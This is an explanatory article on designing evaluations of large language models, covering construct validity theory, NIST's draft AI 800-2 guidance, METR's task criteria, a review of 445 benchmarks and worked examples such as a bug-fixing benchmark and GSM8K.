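# Designing a good LLM evaluation: construct validity, automated scoring, and pass/fail versus continuous scores

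## The parts of a capability evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Most now test large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text, and can also run commands and edit files when other software lets them. Evaluators give the model a set of problems, grade its output and report a score, usually a percentage. Buyers use these scores to choose between products, researchers to track progress in the field, and governments to judge whether a model could help someone do serious harm.

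A capability evaluation measures only what a model is able to do. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, distinguishes it from several other kinds of test. Propensity evaluations estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Safeguard tests look for weaknesses in a model that an attacker could exploit. Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with the model than with, for example, an internet search.

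### From a claim to a number

Suppose a software company wants to test the claim that a model can fix bugs in the company's Python programs. It wants a number that is evidence for or against that claim.

The ability that evaluators want to measure is the *construct*. They can observe only the model's performance on particular occasions, not the construct itself, so they have to define it first. The International Network advises them to write a precise operational definition, list what it leaves out, and measure any sub-components separately. The company defines its construct as the ability to take a program of under 2,000 lines and a user's complaint, and change the code so that the fault is gone and everything else still works. This leaves out large programs, other languages and faults that no user has reported. It also combines two skills, finding a fault and fixing it, which a careful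 evaluator might test separately.

A *task* is one problem for the model. The company writes 40 tasks, each consisting of a small program with one bug added on purpose and a complaint about that bug. A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule. The company uses the 40 programs to represent all the programs it cares about, but it doesn't yet know how well they represent the rest.

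The *harness* is the software around the model during the test, including the prompts, tools, memory and limits. The company's harness provides a command line and a file editor, blocks the internet and stops the model after 30 minutes. The same model might do better with two hours or a better prompt, so the result depends on both the model and the harness.

An *attempt* is one run at one task, from the first prompt to the finished work. A model's output usually differs from run to run because the software picks each piece of text partly at random. The company therefore runs five attempts at each task, 200 in all.

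A *grader* turns an attempt into a score. It can be a rule that compares the answer with a key, a suite of software tests, a second language model (an *LLM judge*) or a person. LLM judges and people often work from a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. The company uses twelve tests per program and hides them from the model. A grader can pass a bad attempt (a *false pass*) or fail a good one (a *false fail*). The company's tests would give a false pass if they missed that the model had only suppressed an error message, and a false fail if the model fixed the fault but renamed a function that one test calls.

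The company gives each attempt a *binary score* of 1 if all twelve tests pass and 0 otherwise. It could have used a *graded score*, which can take more than two values, so that passing nine of the twelve tests would earn 0.75. The company then combines the scores into an aggregate by averaging them. The model passes 125 of its 200 attempts, so the average is 62.5%.

The company can now claim something like "in this harness, the model repairs about six in ten planted faults in small Python programs", which is much narrower than "this model can fix our bugs". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends in AI 800-2, its draft guide to benchmark testing, that evaluators qualify their claims and avoid generalising beyond a benchmark's intended scope (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*).

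### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistent a score is across repeated measurements. *Construct validity* is how well the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct, though measurement theorists have long disagreed about what that requires.

If the company runs its evaluation three more times and gets 61%, 63% and 62%, the score is reliable. But if all 40 planted faults are wrong comparison signs, a "less than" where the program needed "greater than", the score shows only how well the model spots that kind of fault, and a hundred more runs would not reveal the problem. The NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, defines the statistical meaning of *bias* in its glossary as "systematic error in a test score". Averaging over more attempts reduces random error but does not reduce systematic error.

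The wrong comparison signs are a case of *construct underrepresentation*, where the test leaves out important parts of the ability. The other common failure is *construct-irrelevant variance*, where scores differ because of something other than the ability, such as the format of the answer. Validity also depends partly on reliability. If a model scores 45% on one run and 80% on the next, a ten-point lead over another model means very little, however well the tasks match the construct.

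It also matters what "repeating" means, since the company could run the same 40 tasks again or write 40 new ones. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission by a group of its researchers, mentions the two sources of variation that NIST distinguishes in the draft: the randomness of the model's output, and the choice of test items from all those that the evaluators might have used. With T tasks and k attempts at each, the two add up like this:

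variance of the average = (variance between tasks) / T + (variance within tasks) / (T × k)

More attempts shrink only the second term. Suppose two models both score 62.5%. Model A solves 25 of the 40 tasks every time and fails the other 15 every time, while Model B has a 62.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task. On new tasks of the same kind, Model A's standard error (the typical distance between a score and the value it estimates) is 7.7 percentage points, because the company in effect has only 40 observations. Model B's is 3.4 points, because all 200 attempts carry separate information. Rerunning the same tasks would not reveal Model A's larger error, since it would score exactly 62.5% again.

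Another NIST document, AI 800-3, makes this distinction between a model's score on a fixed benchmark and its accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. NIST statisticians analysed the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks using generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can treat questions as a sample from a larger pool. They found that in many cases this method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

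"Reliability" can describe an AI agent (a model that works through a task with tools) or the agent's score. The comment from Princeton University uses it for the agent, to cover how consistently it performs, how well it copes with changed conditions, whether it can predict its own failures and how bad those failures are. In that sense, Model A is more consistent than Model B, and more useful to a company that can learn which jobs not to give it. But Model B's score is still a sound measurement, because an agent's average can be reliable even when its performance is erratic.

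### What the number is for

The International Network puts purpose first among an evaluator's decisions, since the choice of benchmark, the scoring and the reporting all follow from it.

The most common purpose of a capability evaluation is to compare models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, partly to compare it with earlier leading models from the United States and China. The International Network says that evaluators comparing models should always use the same graders and scoring criteria for every model, but it is less strict about prompts and settings. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, so an evaluator who wants to know the most that each model can do may have to adapt it. The tasks must also show differences between the models. They can't do this well if nearly all the models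 score close to the top (a *ceiling effect*) or close to the bottom (a *floor effect*).

An evaluation that tracks progress over years needs a wider range of difficulty, because tasks that separate this year's models may be trivial for later ones. The tasks also have to stay the same and stay out of the training data. If a model has been trained on the tasks or their solutions, which is called *contamination*, its higher scores would look just like progress.

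When the purpose is to decide whether a model is dangerous, underestimating its ability is worse than overestimating it, because the evaluator may clear a model that should not be released. Evaluators therefore put a lot of work into *elicitation*, the search for prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best performance. The purpose can also change how results should be aggregated. Models A and B both average 62.5%, but A solves the same tasks on every attempt, while B has a 62.5% chance of solving each task. If an attacker can try five times and needs to succeed only once, Model A still solves 62.5% of the tasks, but Model B can be expected to solve more than 99% of them. For a company that needs all five attempts to succeed, Model B's figure falls to about 10%.

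A danger evaluation also needs a way to decide which scores are worrying. The American company Scale AI built DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions, with CAISI, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A Scale executive told FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that it gives the government another tool for assessing AI risk. Scale tested roughly 30 models, and the best correctly answered about 67% of the dual-use questions, meaning those whose answers could be used for good or harm. Whether 67% is alarming depends on what a novice could find out without the model and what they could do with the answers, and accuracy alone doesn't measure either.

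### METR's criteria for a good task

METR is a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own. Its *Desiderata* lists the criteria it gives to people who write tasks for it. The document is undated and cites GPT-4 as a current model, but most of its advice does not depend on the model.

Each task yields a score between 0 and 1. METR prefers graded scores whose values reflect how hard they are to reach. If the first half of the points takes ten minutes of work and the second half takes ten hours, a score of 0.5 is misleading. Task writers can also write a family of similar tasks at several levels of difficulty. Scoring should ideally be automatic, and it must be reliable, so that an agent doesn't fail because of a minor formatting error. METR accepts human graders where necessary if they can work quickly from a well-specified rubric.

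The most instructive part is a set of tables that pair a flawed task with a better one. In one flawed task, the agent is meant to use complex digital forensic techniques to answer a yes-no question, but it could just guess. If an agent can solve a share q of such tasks and guesses at the rest, its expected score is q + (1 − q)/2, so an agent that can solve a fifth of them scores 60% on average. METR's improved version can keep the same forensic work, but requires the agent to find a randomly generated string of ten characters. With 26 letters and ten digits, there are about 3.7 quadrillion such strings, so guessing adds almost nothing to the score.

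Another example is a machine learning task in which the agent trains a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, and submits the classifier's predictions for test data. A capable agent could look at the data and write the predictions itself, so METR has the agent submit the classifier instead, and the scoring function runs it on data the agent cannot access.

Unlike these two repairs, a third changes the construct. METR replaces the task "create a video game that humans can play" with creating a payment processing system that has to pass automated test cases, because people would need a long time to score the game. The new task is easier to grade, but it no longer involves making something a person would enjoy. The International Network warns that once evaluators decide to automate, they may favour abilities that a machine can score easily over the ones they set out to measure.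 It recommends treating automation as a design decision in its own right and checking automatic scores against human judgement on a representative sample.

METR wants tasks that would take a professional at least six hours, including some that would take more than twenty, with difficulty spread fairly evenly across the set. If half the tasks were very easy and half very hard, scores would rise quickly, stall for a long time and then rise quickly again, and nobody could extrapolate from them. For a similar reason, the tasks should not all depend on one skill, such as web browsing, since a small improvement in that skill would raise every score at once. For METR, success at most of the tasks should indicate that an agent probably poses a catastrophic risk, while an agent that makes almost no progress on any of them should be very unlikely to pose one.

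METR also rules out incidental difficulty, which includes confusing instructions and heavy dependence on the exact setup. But it wants much of the difficulty to come from mundane problems, such as a broken Python installation, messy data, or unhelpful search results. These demands are consistent because METR wants to measure the ability to get things done in the world, and dealing with messy data is part of that. In a test of mathematical reasoning, the same messy data would be construct-irrelevant.

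### The NIST draft, AI 800-2

METR's criteria apply to single tasks, while NIST's AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, covers the wider evaluation process. NIST released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. It has a glossary and three sections, which cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results.

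Much of the advice covers the steps from a claim about a model to a score. As Smith summarised it, evaluators should state the intended use of the result and the construct being measured, and should document whether a benchmark measures that construct directly or is a proxy for it. They should also report confidence intervals or standard errors. NIST considers the choice of whether to allow internet access during a test especially consequential, because a model may look up the answers. It also considers automated benchmarks a poor fit for subjective or fast-changing tasks and for work that people and models do together.

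The researchers at Princeton University called the structure well-designed but objected to its focus on capability. They had tested 14 models, with five runs per task, and found that accuracy rose steadily from early 2024 to late 2025 while reliability, as they define it, barely improved. They asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

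No final version of AI 800-2 seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the British AI Security Institute announced that the International Network had completed its first guidance document in July. That document builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the January draft. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November, NIST invited comments until 22 February on SP 2400-801, a separate draft on the related subject of uplift.

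## What construct validity means

U.S. professional testing standards define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, calls this a consensus definition and real progress after a century of disagreement. But theorists still dispute whether a construct has to be something real, and whether a test can be invalid because of what people do with its scores. The answers affect what benchmark builders have to show.

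### Content, criterion and construct validity

From 1950 to 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Its main innovation was the term *construct validity*. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained the term at length in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* and distinguished it from more familiar ways of validating a test.

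To establish *content validity*, the tester defines a universe of possible tasks and samples from it systematically. The software company in the bug-fixing example could list every complaint its users made last year and draw 40 at random, instead of planting whatever bugs its engineers thought of.

To check *criterion validity*, the tester compares the scores with a separate measure, called the criterion. If the criterion is measured later, this is *predictive validity*. For example, an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something he does care about. If both measures are taken at about the same time, this is *concurrent validity*, which matters when one test is meant to replace another, as when a multiple-choice spelling test replaces dictation. The company could check predictive validity by comparing several models' scores with the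 share of real faults that each model repairs over the next three months.

Construct validity is needed when no criterion or universe of tasks fully defines the quality the tester wants to measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who thinks counting the dots in a test drawing is a sign of compulsive rigidity and uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so the psychologist has no reason to treat the psychiatrist's ratings as the standard. An evaluator who checks a benchmark of "research ability" against researchers' opinions of each model has the same problem.

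### Constructs in a network of relations

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct by the laws that relate it to other constructs and to observations. They called this system of laws a *nomological network*. The laws can be statistical, but some must involve things people can observe, or nobody could test the network.

Their main example is an invented test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If X is only meant to predict sweating, the correlation is all the evidence the tester needs. If the tester claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, the correlation has other possible explanations, such as academic ambition. So the tester checks what else X correlates with. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how badly a student thinks while receiving painful electric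 shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

Psychologists say a test has *convergent validity* when its scores agree with measures of the same or related constructs, and *discriminant validity* when its scores don't agree with measures of constructs that should be unrelated.

Correlations can also put rough limits on how much of a score's variance comes from the construct, because the square of a correlation is the share of variance that two measures have in common. Suppose psychologists define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity, so at most 84% reflects creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance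 on a laboratory problem that takes some creativity, the lower limit is 0.60² = 36%. Cronbach and Meehl call this lower limit tentative because the test and the laboratory problem might share something other than creativity.

This approach depends on researchers agreeing about the network. If one uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, they may draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence about whether a test is valid. The approach also takes a lot of work. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* argues that few researchers quantify construct validity this way, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

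### The two threats to validity

An evaluator can usually spot construct underrepresentation by comparing the tasks with the definition of the construct. For example, if a benchmark of mathematical reasoning has only competition problems with numerical answers, it leaves out writing proofs.

Construct-irrelevant variance is harder to find. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the irrelevant factor can help or hinder performance. Cronbach and Meehl describe a test of interpreting data in which scores depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" instead of "certainly true", whatever the question. They also recommend watching people take a test. If students often get mathematics questions wrong because they misread them, a low score doesn't necessarily mean they are bad at mathematics.

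If coaching improves both a pupil's test score and their schoolwork, the higher score reflects a real improvement, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Evaluators can use the same check when a developer has trained a language model on problems similar to those in a benchmark. If the model also gets better at repairing the company's real programs, at least part of its gain on the benchmark reflects an improvement in the construct.

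### Whether validity includes consequences

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that content and criterion evidence, rather than being separate kinds of validity, both inform a single judgement about whether the conclusions people draw from a score, and the actions they take because of it, are justified. That judgement also covers the consequences of using the test.

How a test's scores are used matters when judging its validity. For example, a school might make children with low scores on a readiness test wait a year before starting, because such children tend to do badly in their first year. That correlation shows that the test predicts difficulty, but not that waiting helps. To find out whether it does, the school would have to compare low-scoring children who waited with similar children who didn't.

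Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" now refers to two incompatible concerns: support for what a score means and support for how people use it. He thinks this has held back both theory and practice. Shepard, by contrast, treats interpretation and use as one idea.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's position is more useful for evaluators. They agree with Messick's successors that a validity analysis should consider consequences, but they assess decisions based on a score separately from the interpretation of the score. A chemistry benchmark such as DualChem could measure chemical knowledge well and still be a bad basis for deciding which models to release. An evaluator who combined the two assessments might reject a sound test because of one bad use.

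### Whether the construct has to exist

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, give a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. Researchers should therefore study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes.

They argue that a test can correlate with a construct without measuring it. The loudness of thunder correlates closely with the brightness of lightning because both depend on the electrical discharge and its distance. But a microphone doesn't measure brightness, since dimming the flash would not change its reading. They also doubt that a network of correlations can single out one construct. If intelligence is whatever correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with crime, years of schooling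 might fit the description equally well.

Applied strictly, the definition oddly counts a benchmark as valid even when the attribute it is meant to measure has little effect on scores. Suppose coding ability causes a tenth of the differences between models' scores on a benchmark, and familiarity with the answer format causes the rest. The benchmark meets both conditions, so it is valid for coding ability. A defender can consistently reply that whether a test measures an attribute is a separate question from how well it does so. But a buyer needs to know both, and for most benchmarks, how well they measure the attribute is the more pressing question.

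### Kane's argument, applied to a medical exam

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, treats validation as checking an argument. The evaluator sets out every step from a person's answers to the decision about that person, along with the assumptions each step needs, then looks for evidence for and against those assumptions. Kane compares the steps to the spans of a bridge, since the failure of one can be enough to invalidate the whole inference. It therefore makes sense to examine the weakest step most closely.

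The steps are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Researchers in the health professions widely accept this model, according to *Establishing the Validity of Licensing Examination Scores*. Suppose a medical board sets an exam of 200 multiple-choice questions with a pass mark of 65%, and a graduate answers 140 (70%) correctly. The board wants to conclude that she is fit to treat patients.

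*Scoring* is the step where the board turns her answers into a mark of 140. It depends on the answer key being right and on every candidate having had the same time and conditions. If the key had errors in five questions, her correct mark could be anywhere from 135 to 145, still above the 130 she needs. The board can fix the key and mark the exam again.

*Generalisation* is the inference from her 140 to the average she would get on all the questions the board might have asked. If the 200 questions are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), about 3.2 percentage points, so her score is only about one and a half standard errors above the pass mark. An exam of 800 questions would halve the standard error. The board could also plan how many questions to take from each branch of medicine.

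*Extrapolation* is the inference from performance on exam questions to performance in clinical work. In an article on licensing exams, Kane defines professional competence as the ability to use knowledge, skill and judgement on the kinds of problems that come up in practice. An exam question gives the relevant facts and lists the possible answers, but a doctor in a clinic has to get the facts from the patient, decide which tests are worth doing, and work without a list of answers. Adding more exam questions of the same kind would not test these abilities.

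The board could compare exam scores with supervisors' later ratings, but only for candidates who pass, because those who fail never practise. Leaving out the candidates who fail makes the exam look less informative than it is. If scores and ratings are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 across all candidates, and only the better-scoring half pass, the correlation among those who practise is about 0.33.

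*Decision* is the step from clinical ability to a licence, and it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidates are not ready to practise. If 95% of the ready candidates and 20% of the others pass, the board licenses 20 unready doctors and turns away 45 ready candidates. If the board raises the pass mark so that only 80% of the ready candidates and 5% of the others pass, it licenses 5 unready doctors but turns away 180 ready candidates. The exam is the same in both cases, so the board has to choose the pass mark by deciding which mistakes it would rather make.

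Extrapolation is the weakest step because it needs evidence from outside the exam, which is scarce and incomplete. For the other steps, the board can use the exam itself to measure and reduce errors in scoring and generalisation, and it can move the pass mark.

The step is weaker still if a language model takes the exam. The graduate has also spent years at medical school, including supervised work with patients, so the board doesn't need the exam to show that she can talk to a patient or notice when one looks ill. A model that gets 190 questions right has no such record. Generalisation is also less certain, because the questions may have been in its training data. A hospital that wants a model to draft replies to patients would learn more from a sample of its replies than from the exam. Alaa and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that medical benchmarks for language models should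 prioritise construct validity.

### Networks and arguments for language models

Philosophers have carried these disagreements over to language models. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, wants evaluators to return to Cronbach and Meehl. He thinks Kane's approach gives too little help in working out what a construct such as reasoning means, and that Borsboom's requires a commitment nobody can yet defend. It isn't clear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than to behave in ways that resemble human reasoning.

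Freiesleben considers several replies from realists, who hold that a valid test needs a real attribute. They could point to interpretability research, which looks for the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour, but he answers that its findings mostly concern narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or recalling where a landmark is. They could conclude that benchmarks don't measure capabilities at all, but he finds this too restrictive because capability words help people describe and predict what models do. Or they could say that a capability simply is the behaviour. They would then have to give up the causal claim, because doing well on one kind of task doesn't cause a model to do well on another.

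For some constructs, the interpretability reply seems stronger than he allows. If researchers can find the mechanism a model uses to add numbers and show that changing it changes the scores, an addition test could meet Borsboom's conditions even though a reasoning test can't. Evaluators could decide separately for each construct whether its test meets those conditions.

Freiesleben proposes that evaluators write down the network before they build any tests. For reasoning, he uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities in the middle and a general factor at the top. Reasoning is a broad capability that covers tasks such as continuing a number sequence and solving syllogisms. Evaluators build and validate a benchmark for each task, then take a weighted average as the reasoning score. They check that this score rises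 with working memory and, in his example, that it is unrelated to emotional intelligence. Freiesleben says that many current benchmarks also measure unrelated abilities, citing the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues.

He answers Borsboom's complaint that networks are too sparse to pin down a construct by arguing that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, whereas evaluators can easily give a model more benchmarks. This is true, but adding benchmarks does not increase the number of models. With 30 models, a correlation of 0.50 between two benchmarks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.73. Even this wide interval assumes the models are independent, and several versions from one company are not.

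Correlated properties, such as thunder and lightning, are a harder problem for Freiesleben. A model with more training may reason better and also remember more of the problems it has seen, so a benchmark that mostly measured memory could correlate with everything that the nomological network links to reasoning. Freiesleben accepts that correlations don't prove a causal structure. He claims only that a real one would produce them, so a good fit is necessary but not sufficient. Evaluators need experiments to test the causal structure itself. Cronbach and Meehl considered a retest after a deliberate intervention more powerful than a simple retest. For example, an evaluator could rewrite familiar problems so that remembered answers are wrong and see which models' scores fall.

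When the results don't fit the network, the fault may be in the benchmark, the theory or both. Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would be unexpected under the human theory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. That is a reasonable starting point, but always blaming the benchmark would protect the human theory from any evidence against it. Freiesleben also accepts that the network for language models may differ from the human one.

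Freiesleben and Zezulka applied Kane's approach to machine-learning benchmarks in general in an October 2025 paper. In their scheme, a measurement supports a conclusion only when combined with stated assumptions, and broader conclusions need more assumptions. If the evidence for an assumption is weak, the evaluator narrows the conclusion.

They try this on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers used for years to track progress. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The scoring was also generous, since a model got full credit if any of its five guesses was right, even if the other four were unrelated to the picture. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often they will be wrong elsewhere.

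Interpreting a low score also requires assumptions. In a 2017 competition, 160 teams tried to predict how life had turned out for a group of 15-year-olds. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for predicting school grades was 0.19. Young people's lives may be inherently unpredictable, or the data may have been inadequate. It covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, and left out things that mattered, such as one child's friends and supporters outside the family. Similarly, an evaluator who concludes from low scores that no current model can do something dangerous is assuming that the elicitation was thorough.

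The objection that Kane's approach says too little about what a construct means has some force here, because an evaluator could check every assumption about a "reasoning" benchmark without deciding what reasoning is. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore require a theory of the construct, which can be a nomological network, whenever the conclusion is about a hidden ability. The company with the buggy programs can probably do without a network if it claims only that a model can repair faults like the ones its users report, but it would need one to claim that the model "understands code".

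### Tests made for people

A test that measures an ability in people may not measure the same ability in a model. One reason is contamination, since a model may have seen published intelligence tests in training, but new questions would not always solve the problem. For example, a digit-span test measures working memory in people because they hear a list of digits only once and must remember it to repeat it. A language model given the list as text can still read it when it answers, so the same task mostly tests copying.

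Freiesleben and Zezulka agree that researchers should not simply give human tests to language models. Freiesleben still starts from a theory of human abilities, because people who read that a model can "reason" will understand the word as they would for a person. This is a good argument for borrowing the definition of an ability, but it doesn't justify borrowing the test. A benchmark named after a human ability still needs tasks that a model can't do well without that ability.

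## Turning a capability into tasks

To turn a capability such as "reasoning" into a few hundred tasks, a benchmark builder has to define the term, split the capability into parts, work out which tasks could test it and choose some of them. They also have to remove demands unrelated to the capability, vary the difficulty, check every task and keep some secret.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers had built 445 benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts contained "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed these to 522, mostly by removing papers that didn't introduce their own benchmark. Twenty-nine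 experts then checked the remaining papers and kept 445.

One main reviewer per paper answered a fixed list of questions about the ability, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. Benchmark builders defined what they were measuring in 78.2% of the papers and offered evidence of validity in 53.4%. They used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results in only 16.0%, so readers couldn't tell from the other papers whether a small lead was due to chance.

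To check the coding, two reviewers independently read each of 46 randomly chosen papers. Bean and colleagues measured their agreement with a version of kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from picking answers at random. Kappa averaged .524 over 30 questions, which is moderate, but it was very low for some. The reviewers agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined what it measured (a kappa of .073). Two people who each said "yes" to a random 78% of papers would agree more often, about 66% of the time, so the 78.2% is a rough figure at best. Kappa was also low for the sampling method (.122) and for evidence of validity (.305).

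The review also leaves out anything after 2024 and benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference. The automatic screening probably lost some relevant papers, since it wrongly rejected one of the nine relevant papers in a test sample of 50. The reviewers coded only what researchers wrote, which is an imperfect measure of how good their benchmarks are, because a team may have had a clear definition and left it out of the paper.

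### From a definition to a sample

An operational definition should let a stranger decide whether a task belongs in the benchmark and whether an attempt at it succeeded. The software company's definition of fixing a reported bug allows both decisions, unlike "coding ability."

Bean and colleagues found that 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a widely agreed definition. "Harmlessness" is a typical contested term. When there is no consensus, they suggest also stating what the term excludes. A definition of reasoning, for example, could exclude repeating memorised answers.

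They classed 61.2% of the abilities as composites and recommend measuring the parts separately. The company could write a second version of each task that tells the model where the fault is. If the model repairs 60% of the faults when it has to find them and 90% when it is told where they are, its main weakness is finding them, which the 60% score alone would not show.

For content validity, the builder then has to sample from the task space, meaning all the tasks that fit the definition. The easiest method is *convenience sampling*, which means using whatever dataset is already available. It was the only method in 12.3% of the benchmarks and one of several in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark made from them would not predict how well a model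 handles larger numbers.

Benchmark builders used *targeted sampling*, deliberately picking tasks from a space they had defined, in 55.2% of cases. They used *criterion sampling*, which keeps every item that meets stated rules, in 46.2%, and many combined methods. The rules used in criterion sampling can change what the benchmark measures.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from public Python projects, each with a description of a real problem and the code as it was before the fix. The original collectors kept only fixes that the project's maintainers had accepted and that included changes to the project's tests. Reviewers then removed tasks with unclear descriptions or unsuitable tests. Each rule makes grading easier, but together they favour small, isolated bugs. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that annotators expected an experienced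 engineer to need less than an hour for about 90% of the tasks and more than four hours for only three. The tasks come from just twelve projects. Nearly half are from the web framework Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can make small, well-described repairs to well-known Python code, but weaker evidence that it can design a new feature or work in a company's private code.

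Random sampling avoids this kind of selection within the list the builder draws from, but only 17.1% of the benchmarks used it. Random sampling can also miss rare tasks that matter. Suppose 50 of the software company's 1,000 complaints from last year concern lost data. A random draw of 40 complaints would include two of these on average, but about one draw in eight would include none.

The company could instead use *stratified sampling*, drawing a set number from each type of complaint, but it would have to weight the results by how common each type is. Say it draws 20 complaints about wrong output, 10 about crashes and 10 about lost data, and the model fixes 75%, 60% and 30% of them. The plain average is 60%. If the three types make up 70%, 25% and 5% of all complaints, the weighted average is 69%, which is the better estimate for all complaints.

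### Side demands, difficulty and checking

A *side demand* is anything a task requires that isn't part of the construct. Side demands are a common cause of construct-irrelevant variance. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks in the review required a structured response, such as JSON, a data format with strict rules about brackets and quotation marks. A model that solves the problem but misplaces a bracket may get no credit.

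Bean and colleagues suggest testing such skills separately, so the evaluator knows how many failures to expect from them. They also suggest letting the model retry when only the format is wrong. If a reasoning task depends on certain facts, the evaluator can first ask for those facts directly. It is often easier to remove the demand by putting the facts in the question or accepting the answer in any readable form.

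Difficulty is hard to judge in advance. GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of science questions whose writers labelled each one as hard for undergraduates, hard for graduates, or expert level. But NIST's *New Report* shows that all three groups had nearly the same median difficulty for the models in the AI 800-3 analysis. Different questions may be hard for models than for people, or the labels may be wrong even for people. So a builder who wants an even spread of difficulty needs to try the tasks on models of different strengths.

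Another option is to generate tasks with software that has a difficulty setting. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) generates arithmetic word problems of any complexity this way. But it uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so it makes problems harder mainly by making them longer. The hardest problems therefore also test how well a model keeps track of a long text. The wording is also less varied than in problems people write.

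Builders also need to check every task, because wrong answer keys distort scores most when models are good. If 4% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores about 96%, and a builder who doesn't know about the errors may conclude that the model still makes mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) found errors of this kind throughout popular benchmarks and revised examples from fifteen of them. Leading models still failed some of the corrected tasks, including elementary word problems. These failures had been hard to notice because people could attribute a score just below 100% to faulty keys.

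One thorough way to check a task is to have a second person solve it without seeing the intended answer. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how Scale AI did this for GSM1k, a set of new grade school arithmetic problems. Scale AI discarded every problem where the two answers differed. It started with 2,108 problems and had 1,419 left after this stage.

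### GSM8K as a worked example

Scale AI modelled its problems on GSM8K, which OpenAI researchers published in 2021 and which became a standard test of mathematical reasoning. Bean and colleagues chose GSM8K to demonstrate their eight recommendations. In a typical problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to calculate how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. The model has to work out which numbers to multiply and know how many weeks are in a year.

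The first recommendation is to define the phenomenon. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) presented GSM8K as a set of about 8,500 school math problems useful for probing "informal reasoning ability". Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and they attributed the difficulty to both interpreting the question and reasoning through the steps. Bean and colleagues approve of the definition but would measure how much each problem depends on reading and on reasoning.

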